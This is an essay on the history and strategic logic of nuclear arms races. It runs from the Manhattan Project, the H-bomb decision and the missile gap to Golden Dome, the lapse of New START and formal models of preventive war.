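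Work on the bomb continued after the reason for the race had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come from Britain to Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, was one of the few people to act on the news. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as saying that he joined because he believed only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. He had never envisaged using one, even against the Germans.

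In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because Soviet soldiers were dying in their thousands to hold down the German army. He could see that if the Americans were taking this long, the Germans were unlikely to be first. In *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

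When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project were not troubled by the question. Rotblat wrote this account from memory forty years later. His colleagues also never had to answer his argument at the time, because the laboratory's intelligence chief had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Still, if fear of Germany had been what kept the project going, more people should have left with him.

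Einstein later said that he would never have "lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. He couldn't have known that in 1939, and the decision to start was defensible given what he did know, even though Germany never built a bomb.

### Stalin's decision of August 1945

The Soviet government had much better evidence of a rival's programme than the Allies had of Germany's, but for four years it did rather little. A Soviet agent in Britain passed on the MAUD report, which reached Moscow in October 1941. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. The German army was also approaching the city, which was a more urgent problem than a bomb that might exist in three years. In September 1942, after he had also received news of German work, Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium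 bomb was possible. As late as May 1945, Beria and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, were asking for only about 400 more people.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority, even though the Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

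Unlike Frisch and Peierls, Stalin knew that his rival had the bomb and had used it. He had to anticipate how Washington would exploit it. According to Holloway, he did not expect an American attack any time soon, though he did expect another great war in twenty or thirty years. His more immediate worry was diplomatic. Three Soviet officials who were with him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 recalled him saying that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the post-war settlement. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if President Truman had told him about the American one openly. Insecurity, bargaining power and great-power status all gave him reason to build one, and the record doesn't allow anyone to separate these motives cleanly.

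### The hydrogen bomb: the case against and Truman's decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted it would take four or five years, but York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that nearly everyone in Washington reacted as if it were a great surprise. The bomb was late by Moscow's schedule, as Kurchatov had originally promised it for 1947.

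Several American scientists and politicians, among them the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, thought the United States should respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists had studied the theory for seven years, at low priority and with no practical result. The advocates argued that the Russians were bound to succeed eventually, and that forgoing the bomb would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

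The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers under J. Robert Oppenheimer whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) answered on 30 October. It gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, and noted that once the ignition problem was solved, only the difficulty of delivery would limit the bomb's explosive power. None of the eight members present would endorse a crash programme.

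Six of the advisers, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb because they feared it "might become a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion that condemned the weapon on moral grounds, if anything, more severely, but they tied American restraint to an invitation to other nations to make the same pledge.

The committee's case was strategic as well as ethical, though much of the later argument has treated the dispute as ethics against strategy. It accepted that the Russians might go ahead, but denied that being second would be intolerable. It argued that if they used a Super against the United States, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". Fermi and Rabi also questioned how well a rival could hide its progress, since instruments could probably detect a test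 even without inspectors. The committee also recommended producing more fissile material, doing more work on battlefield weapons and testing the "booster", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* (1949), the commissioners referred the matter to Truman because they could not agree, though most of them sided with the committee. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work would go ahead. By the usual account of his last meeting on the subject, which took a few minutes, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that this left no choice. On this account, he decided without needing to know whether they had started.

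Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1946. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* recounts that in 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on American design work so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort. No such effort existed, but they responded by adding a second team of theorists, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. In the summer of 1949 the physicists recommended going further, but Beria was busy with the atomic bomb and did nothing.

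Truman's announcement prompted Beria to act. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, the first Soviet meeting on the subject took place within four days. On 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered the development of two hydrogen bomb designs. Soviet records indicate that the American decision came first and was the immediate cause of the Soviet one, whereas York had written that both countries began their high-priority programmes at about the same time.

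The tests followed in this order. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton that of a thousand.

| Date | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | First superbomb, fuelled with liquid deuterium |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb, no fusion |
| 12 August 1953 | "Layer cake" (USSR) | 400 kilotons | Some fusion, but with a limit on its size |
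| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Superbomb that could easily be adapted for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (USSR) | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet superbomb |

How close the race was depends on whether the layer cake (third row) counts as a hydrogen bomb. If it does, the Soviet Union was nine months behind and Truman's haste looks wise. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) rejects that comparison because the Soviet Union first tested a design like Mike three years after the Americans did. The layer cake was still a serious weapon. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts its power at twenty times that of the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it.

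### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the superbomb himself, concluded in *The Advisors* (1976) that the Oppenheimer committee had been right and that the United States could safely have held back. In his article on the debate, he tests this with two alternative histories. In both, Truman follows the committee's advice and the Soviet Union builds the bomb anyway. The Soviet "layer cake" bomb explodes on schedule in August 1953, and the United States detects it at once and only then begins a crash programme.

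| | First Soviet superbomb | First American superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1955 | November 1952 |
| York's worst plausible case | November 1955 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| York's most probable case | 1957 or 1958 | September 1955 to April 1956 |

The later American date assumes that the programme would have taken as long starting in 1953 as it did starting in 1950. York thought it would probably have gone faster, with better computers and results from the booster test. At worst, the United States would have been about five months behind. Getting from a first test to a useful number of weapons takes years, and the Americans had the greater production capacity. In the meantime, they would have had the 500-kiloton King bomb and a large atomic stockpile.

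York's most probable case rests on a guess that Mike showed the Soviet physicists that a much better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues. Soviet documents that became available later don't support this. Officials in Moscow did not know how powerful Mike had been and weren't certain that it was thermonuclear. York still seems to have been right that an American test alerted the Soviet physicists to a better design, but the test seems to have been Bravo, in March 1954. According to Goncharov, news of Bravo persuaded them that an effective design must exist, and they concluded by elimination that it had to have two stages. Within about a month they found the missing principle, which was to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Without Bravo they would probably have taken longer, but nobody can say how much longer, because they had been looking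 for a two-stage design since 1952.

Judging by other Soviet evidence, York was probably too pessimistic in assuming that the Soviet programme would have started when it did even without Truman's announcement. But Fuchs had already given the Soviets a design that used radiation to compress fusion fuel in its initiating stage. Soviet physicists made it a backup and did not analyse it. If they had taken it more seriously, they might have had a superbomb well before 1955, a worse outcome than York's worst plausible case.

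The committee's claim that atomic bombs were a comparable reprisal seems somewhat overstated in hindsight. Holloway mentions a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory which found that the roughly 1,000 American bombs of 1953 could not have won a war against the Soviet Union, while the thermonuclear arsenal of 1957 could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. But deterrence requires much less than the ability to win a war. A Soviet leader with a few superbombs in 1955 would still have had to expect hundreds of atomic explosions in return, provided enough American bombers survived to deliver them.

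Sakharov's judgement is often contrasted with York's. In his memoirs, quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed on either way. Sakharov was 28 when Truman made his decision and had no part in the Soviet leadership's discussions. But what is known of Stalin fits his view. Stalin told colleagues that if the West thought it could intimidate them, it would keep doing so, and he was unlikely to be moved by moral example.

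Soviet leaders would very probably have built the hydrogen bomb eventually, but Beria's neglect of the physicists' recommendation in 1949 suggests that they were in no hurry until they heard that the Americans were building one.

Sakharov and York were also answering different questions. Sakharov's evidence undermines Fermi and Rabi's hope for a joint pledge and the majority's hope of setting an example. York's two alternative histories assume that the Soviet Union would not reciprocate American restraint, so refuting him requires showing that a Soviet lead of some months, or perhaps a year or two, would have endangered the United States.

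York knew when the Soviet tests took place, but Truman had to decide without that knowledge, four months after learning that American officials had misjudged the Soviet atomic bomb. The committee had already argued in October 1949 that the existing stockpile would deter an attack whoever built the Super first, and this argument did not depend on the test dates.

### Momentum, prestige and domestic politics

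Fear was never the only motive, and York came to stress momentum. In the preface to his book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he argued that the United States drove the arms race faster than its own security required because it was richer and had more dynamic science. Scientists had ideas for weapons, and the country could afford to try them. This account fits the last months of the Manhattan Project well. By then the government had built the factories, the physicists wanted to see the result, and stopping would have required a deliberate decision.

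It fits 1949 less well, because the idea of the Super had been around for seven years without getting much money. The new factor was the Soviet test, which changed domestic politics as well as the military outlook. Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia and China, the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin, and many Americans had counted on the atomic monopoly to offset the communist bloc's larger armies. McMahon, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had his own staff studying the hydrogen bomb that autumn (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950). A president who refused to build the hydrogen bomb would have had to defend the decision in public after any Soviet success.

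In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1986* (1986), York recalled thinking in the early 1950s that technology was the only important advantage the United States had over a bloc containing almost half the world's population. Someone who believed that would have wanted the hydrogen bomb even if it were certain that the Russians could never build one.

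Fear of a rival's future weapon explains the start of the Manhattan Project better than anything else, although a bomb that might be ready before the war ended was attractive whatever Germany was doing. After November 1944 that fear explains very little, unless one counts Groves's early interest in the Soviet Union. Stalin was responding to a weapon that already existed, and fear of American pressure mattered at least as much as fear of attack. Fear explains why Truman needed to respond to the Soviet test. His choice of the Super has to be explained by politics and the persistence of its advocates, because the committee had offered more and better atomic bombs as a response to the same danger.

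Fear of a rival's future weapon explains the Soviet order of February 1950 more fully than it explains the other decisions. Beria wrote to Stalin that the bomb would be difficult and very expensive, but that the enemy was going to have it and so they needed it too. Sakharov justified his work by the danger of an American monopoly, much as American physicists justified theirs by the danger of a Soviet one, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. Even here, Holloway sees a good deal of imitation, and Beria's letter would read much the same whether the motive was fear or imitation.

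## Sizing forces by forecasts of the rival: the missile gap and missile defence

By the late 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and planners on each side had to decide how many bombers and missiles they needed to carry them. They had to forecast the rival's forces, because a new missile would enter service years after it was ordered and face whatever the rival had by then. In late 1965 the Pentagon expected its next submarine missile, Poseidon, to be ready in August 1970. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara counted on about three years' warning of a new Soviet programme. If the Pentagon had waited for such a warning before starting on Poseidon, the missile would have been more than a year late.

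So planners have to forecast, and they would rather build too many missiles, which wastes money, than too few, which might tempt the rival to attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reprints a conversation from December 1962 in which McNamara, who thought the extra money well spent, advised President Kennedy to work out how many nuclear weapons the country needed, then "take that requirement and double it and buy it".

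A small calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a planner wants to match the rival missile for missile and thinks it will have between 100 and 500 in ten years, with every number equally likely. Suppose also that having one missile too few is nine times as bad as having one too many. If *q* is the chance of needing the next missile, it is worth ordering when 9*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 10 per cent. That is true up to 460 missiles, so the planner orders about 50 per cent more than the middle forecast of 300.

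Suppose the rival had meant to stop at 200. Its planners see the other side preparing to build 460, allow for error in the same way, and order 500. Ten years later the first planner's worst case has come true, and the first side's 460 looks slightly too low. Nobody can tell from the final numbers whether the rival would have built 500 anyway.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955 Soviet pilots flew new long-range bombers over Moscow at an air show, and some of the aircraft apparently circled back past the crowd. American intelligence analysts soon forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such bombers by about 1960. It built far fewer, while the United States built more than 700 B-52s.

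The mistake seems to have made analysts less cautious about the next forecast. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), estimators presumed that Moscow had cut back its bombers in favour of missiles. In August 1957 Moscow announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American estimators judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

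The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the gap as a comparison between the ICBMs the United States then planned to build and those it expected the Soviet Union to have. The estimators lowered their forecast over the next two years, and in February 1960 they gave their first figures for launchers, which mattered more than missiles in storage. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (2011) compares those figures with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. The table adds the revised estimate of September 1961, from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

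| Soviet ICBM launchers | Agreed estimate, Feb 1960 | Air Force, Feb 1960 | Agreed estimate, Sept 1961 | Air Force, Sept 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 250 | 91 |

The February 1960 figures rested on very little evidence. Analysts could follow Soviet test flights fairly well, but they had not identified a single ICBM launch site in the field. They derived the low end of their range from what one factory could produce and the high end from what two could. They also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show that there was none. This was reasonable given Soviet secrecy, but it meant that searching and finding nothing could not lower the estimate. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, admitted in an unpublished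 note of February 1961 that the evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt that the weapon's importance left him no choice.

A panel of missile experts correctly inferred from the slow pace of Soviet testing that Moscow was not running a crash programme. The panel had expected 20 to 30 further tests by July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. When the estimators adopted this view, critics accused them of changing the standard by which they judged the threat. Thomas Gates, the new secretary of defense, had told Congress in January 1960 that analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, then spent a long day explaining to a sceptical Senate hearing that the evidence had also improved.

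Many people gained from high estimates. The Air Force, whose estimates were the highest, would operate most of the missiles and bombers that the United States bought in response. The Army, which wouldn't, often dissented with lower estimates. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing, was on the Democratic ticket with Kennedy ten months later, and Kennedy made the gap a campaign issue. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Self-interest doesn't explain all the high estimates, though. The State Department, which didn't buy missiles, sided with the Air Force on the high end of the range for mid-1961. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread the data.

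Satellite photographs settled most of the argument in 1961. By September, analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They found only a few launch complexes. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy just a handful of their first ICBM, which was too cumbersome to field in quantity, and wait for a better one. The analysts had earlier taken continued tests of the first missile as a sign that Soviet leaders meant to deploy it widely.

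The same photographs confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe. American politicians had been worrying instead about missiles that could reach the United States.

### A thousand Minutemen

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 656 missiles in Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara (1967) said in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* that 400 delivered warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 warheads.

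The missile gap does not explain this very well, because McNamara had known for more than a year that the gap was false when he advised Kennedy to double the requirement. The political scientist Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributed the figure of 1,000 largely to bargaining. The Air Force wanted many more Minutemen, and McNamara thought Congress would not accept many fewer.

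The September 1961 estimate drastically cut the figure for the current Soviet force, but its drafters still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. They thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or possibly 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Added to their figures for mid-1963, that pace would have produced between 475 and 725 launchers by mid-1967. The actual number was about 570, so their projected pace was roughly right, although they had been wrong about how soon the build-up would come.

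It is hard to say whether the American build-up helped to cause this. The Soviet force grew fastest after the Minuteman missiles were in their silos and after Moscow had backed down over Cuba, so fear and humiliation are both plausible motives. President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, warned against underestimating how far the Soviets felt "under the gun", according to a summary by the Office of the Historian. Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, doubted that American restraint would have made any difference, saying that the Soviets built up when the United States did and that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up".

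### Missile defence and multiple warheads

Defences make the forecasting problem worse, because each side has to guess how well the other's will work. Suppose a country needs 400 warheads to reach their targets, and its rival might build 300 interceptors. If each interceptor could stop one warhead, the country would need 700. It has to order the extra 300 before anyone knows whether the interceptors work, and it will still have those warheads if the interceptors turn out to be useless.

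In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. American analysts also saw a second, more widespread system whose purpose they could not determine. It turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American defence in return. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to Johnson on missile defence reports that they recommended Nike-X, a system that would give the whole country some cover and 25 cities a local defence. McNamara opposed it because he expected Moscow to respond by adding missiles, leaving a Soviet attack no less likely and about as damaging as before.

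He preferred to make sure that American missiles could get through, mainly by using the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Adding warheads to a missile is usually much cheaper than adding interceptors to stop them. The Pentagon sped up work on Poseidon, which carried MIRVs, in case the Soviet Union built a full-scale missile defence and put MIRVs on its own large ICBMs. The Soviet Union had done neither at the time. It never built a nationwide defence, and it deployed its first MIRVed missile only in 1974, four years after the United States.

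McNamara and Johnson tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up missile defence at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that Johnson failed to convince him and McNamara then explained at length how the arms race would go. McNamara gave this talk over lunch to a "bemused" Kosygin (National Security Archive, 2021).

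That September McNamara made the argument in public. He said that whatever either side intended, its actions, "or even realistically potential actions", would trigger reactions by the other, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race. Including potential actions extended the argument to weapons that nobody has built. U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records that, after explaining why a heavy defence would provoke the Soviet Union, McNamara nevertheless announced a light one against China. China was not the only reason, as Rostow (1967) had noted in August in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the light system would also protect Minuteman silos against a Soviet attack.

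The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 put McNamara's reasoning into law. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each. The treaty removed part of the uncertainty that planners had been buying weapons to cover, because if each side could be sure that the other's defence would stay that small, neither needed more warheads to overcome a larger one.

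The ABM Treaty came too late to stop MIRVs. The agreement on offensive weapons that accompanied it froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and by then the United States had MIRVs in service. American planners had wanted MIRVs to get through a missile defence, but a missile with three accurate warheads might also destroy more than one enemy silo, so Soviet leaders could see them as part of a first strike.

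Within a few years, officials in Washington had the same fear. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) reports that the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year by the mid-1970s, when the American ICBM force had about 2,200 in all. Some intelligence projections put the Soviet total as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, but it never reached half that number.

### Wohlstetter's evidence and the argument about budgets

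By the early 1970s, many American critics of the arms race held that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built forces to match its own estimates. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) tested this claim in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* by comparing what the Soviet Union deployed with the long-range predictions of Soviet forces that secretaries of defense had given Congress between 1962 and 1971.

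| Type of weapon | Predictions | Middle of range too high | Top of range too high | Average ratio of middle to actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.77 |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | – |

These ratios understate the forecasters' errors, because the totals include launchers that the Soviet Union had already built or started when the forecasts were made. Counting only later additions, the Soviet ICBM force grew on average three times as much as the middle of the forecast range. Wohlstetter suspected that officials, embarrassed by the missile gap, had gone from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. Many also assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities, because they thought that was all it should want.

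He added that even the missile gap involved only ICBMs. American analysts had underestimated Soviet medium-range launchers by about as much as they had overestimated ICBMs.

This refutes the claim that the United States *always* overestimated Soviet forces. It is weaker evidence against the idea of worst-case planning, because the United States did not build its force around the predictions in Wohlstetter's table. In his memorandum on missile defence, McNamara observed that Soviet ICBMs had exceeded the intelligence forecast but not the "higher than expected" threat for which the United States had planned. Even a low forecast can lead to a very large order if planners add a large enough margin. The New York Review of Books published a similar argument in reply to Wohlstetter, that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the official worst case and that pessimistic officials treated the worst case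 as the probable one. The first of these claims is hard to reconcile with the 42 predictions in which the Soviets reached or passed the top of the secretary's range, unless "worst case" means something higher than that.

Wohlstetter also objected to inferring a state's response from its forecast. A government that expects a huge Soviet force may decide that competing is hopeless. McNamara gave the expected growth of Soviet missiles as his reason for not defending American cities. A low forecast can instead encourage a state to build. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, but No "Race"*, points to the vast American air defences of the 1950s, which looked worthwhile partly because planners assumed that they would not have to face ICBMs before the late 1960s. Fear of a rival's future force therefore predicts some response, but not its size or even its direction.

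American institutions, rather than the rival's forces, may have determined what the United States ordered. Congressman Les Aspin said in 1974 that the Pentagon's real competition was never with the Soviet Union: "it's the Army vs. the Navy". The 1,000 Minuteman missiles fit this view. So does the light missile defence of 1967, which the secretary of defense announced in a speech that argued against missile defence. Wohlstetter accepted that bureaucracies mattered a good deal but saw no reason why they should push spending up, since other departments compete for the same money and some officials' job is to cut spending. By his figures, American strategic budgets had fallen almost continuously since the high plateau of 1956–61.

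Budgets are an odd measure to rely on here, because MIRVs were attractive partly for being cheap, and they roughly doubled the number of warheads on American ICBMs while the number of missiles stayed about the same. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but noted that each superpower was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes. Forecasts probably decided which programmes officials could defend, while budgets and service rivalries had more to do with how many weapons they bought.

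### China, Golden Dome and the end of New START

China's nuclear buildup is a recent case of the kind Wohlstetter described. In its 2020 annual report on China, the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s and expected it at least to double within a decade. In the 2022 edition, it put the stockpile above 400. Satellite photographs had meanwhile revealed some 300 new missile silos in three fields. In the December 2025 edition, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s and noted slower growth, but still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia each have around 4,000.

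The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and for two decades afterwards it sized its national missile defence to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Golden Dome, which President Trump announced in 2025, is meant to stop Chinese and Russian missiles too. Its most ambitious part would be interceptors in orbit that hit missiles shortly after launch. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) reports that companies are competing to build them, though none yet exists. The Pentagon puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office puts it at $1.2 trillion, according to *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). In early October, Congress had still not passed the bill that would fund it for 2027.

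Most of the interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment, so the system needs many for each missile it might have to stop. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society report that estimates 1,600 or more for a single modern solid-fuelled ICBM. At that ratio, China could offset 1,600 new interceptors by building one more missile and launching it with the rest. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) argue against the project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

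If they are right, Beijing ought to be able to ignore it. But a Chinese planner ordering missiles now has to think about American defences in the 2040s, much like the Americans who ordered MIRVs against a Soviet defence that never came. A defence that fails may therefore still lead a rival to build more weapons. This one can't have started the Chinese build-up, since the silos came several years earlier. Earlier American defences may have contributed, along with the growing accuracy of American conventional weapons and a wish for the standing of a great power. Beijing has not said enough for outsiders to judge how much each mattered.

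New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Moscow had offered to keep observing the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). No talks were under way in August. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reported in *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026) that Moscow requires a new agreement to take account of NATO's combined forces.

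The end of the limits matters sooner than the long lead times above might suggest, because either country could enlarge its deployed force without building anything new. Both keep warheads in storage and have missiles that can carry more than they do now. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use this spare capacity. Without treaty inspections, each side has to estimate how much of its spare capacity the other is using.

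In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable for it and announced no talks on limiting arms (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

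The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump had told Fox News that morning that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. He said a country needs only "about ten", but that cutting so deeply would be hard for him.

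## Preventive attack: striking before a rival grows stronger

Matching a rival's forecast forces is expensive, and the expense recurs every year for as long as the rival keeps building. A government that is still stronger may consider attacking instead. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives one reason: a single war can look cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. But wars destroy things both sides want to keep, so two governments that understood their situation ought to be able to agree on something better. Much of the theory of preventive attack is about why they sometimes can't reach such an agreement.

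### The commitment problem

Suppose two states dispute land worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting, and both know that state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such bargains exist under very broad conditions. On this account, rational states still fight for essentially one of two reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to lie about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they cannot settle on a bargain they both prefer to war because one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

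Take a rising state and a declining one, which is declining only in the sense that its rival is catching up. They dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each values next year's prize at nine tenths of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so having the whole prize for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good. This year the declining state would win with a probability of 0.8, but from next year on its chance is only 0.3. War costs it 1 in either case. Its choices are worth the following:

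- **Fighting now:** 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.
- **Fighting next year:** 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The rising state knows this, so from next year it will concede only enough to avoid a war, which is 0.2 a year.
- **Waiting:** at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, even if the rising state hands over the whole of this year's prize.

So the declining state attacks, even though both states would do better with a permanent division. A division that gave the declining state 0.75 a year for ever would be worth 7.5 to it and 2.5 to its rival, which could expect less than 2 from a war this year. The rising state would promise this, but next year it could demand 0.8 for itself, and the declining state would give way because fighting would no longer get it anything better. Both states can foresee this, so the declining state can't rely on the promise.

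A declining state can have reason to attack without misjudging its rival. It may even be certain that the rival will never attack, but, as Fearon puts it, fear the peace it will have to accept later. In the spiral models of Jervis and Kydd, by contrast, states arm because they are unsure of each other's motives. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia had never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

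More information can make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain knew far more about Hitler's aims in August 1939 than it had a year earlier, and was more ready to fight. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of victory fell from 80 to 30 per cent by three points a year, over about seventeen years. The rising state could then keep the peace by leaving its rival 97 per cent of the prize in the first year, 94 per cent in the second, and so on. Each concession would make up for the small loss of strength that followed. Powell's general condition for war is:

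δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the rising and declining states could secure by fighting, *B* is the value of holding the whole prize forever, and δ is the discount factor. The left side measures how much stronger the rising state becomes from one year to the next, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. If each would save 1, the right side is 2. The left side is 4.4 for the sudden shift, so they fight, but only 0.17 in the first year of the gradual shift. Economies seldom overtake one another fast enough to meet this condition. A country's first nuclear weapon might meet it, since within a year or two it can change what others can force on that country.

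### How nuclear retaliation changes the calculation

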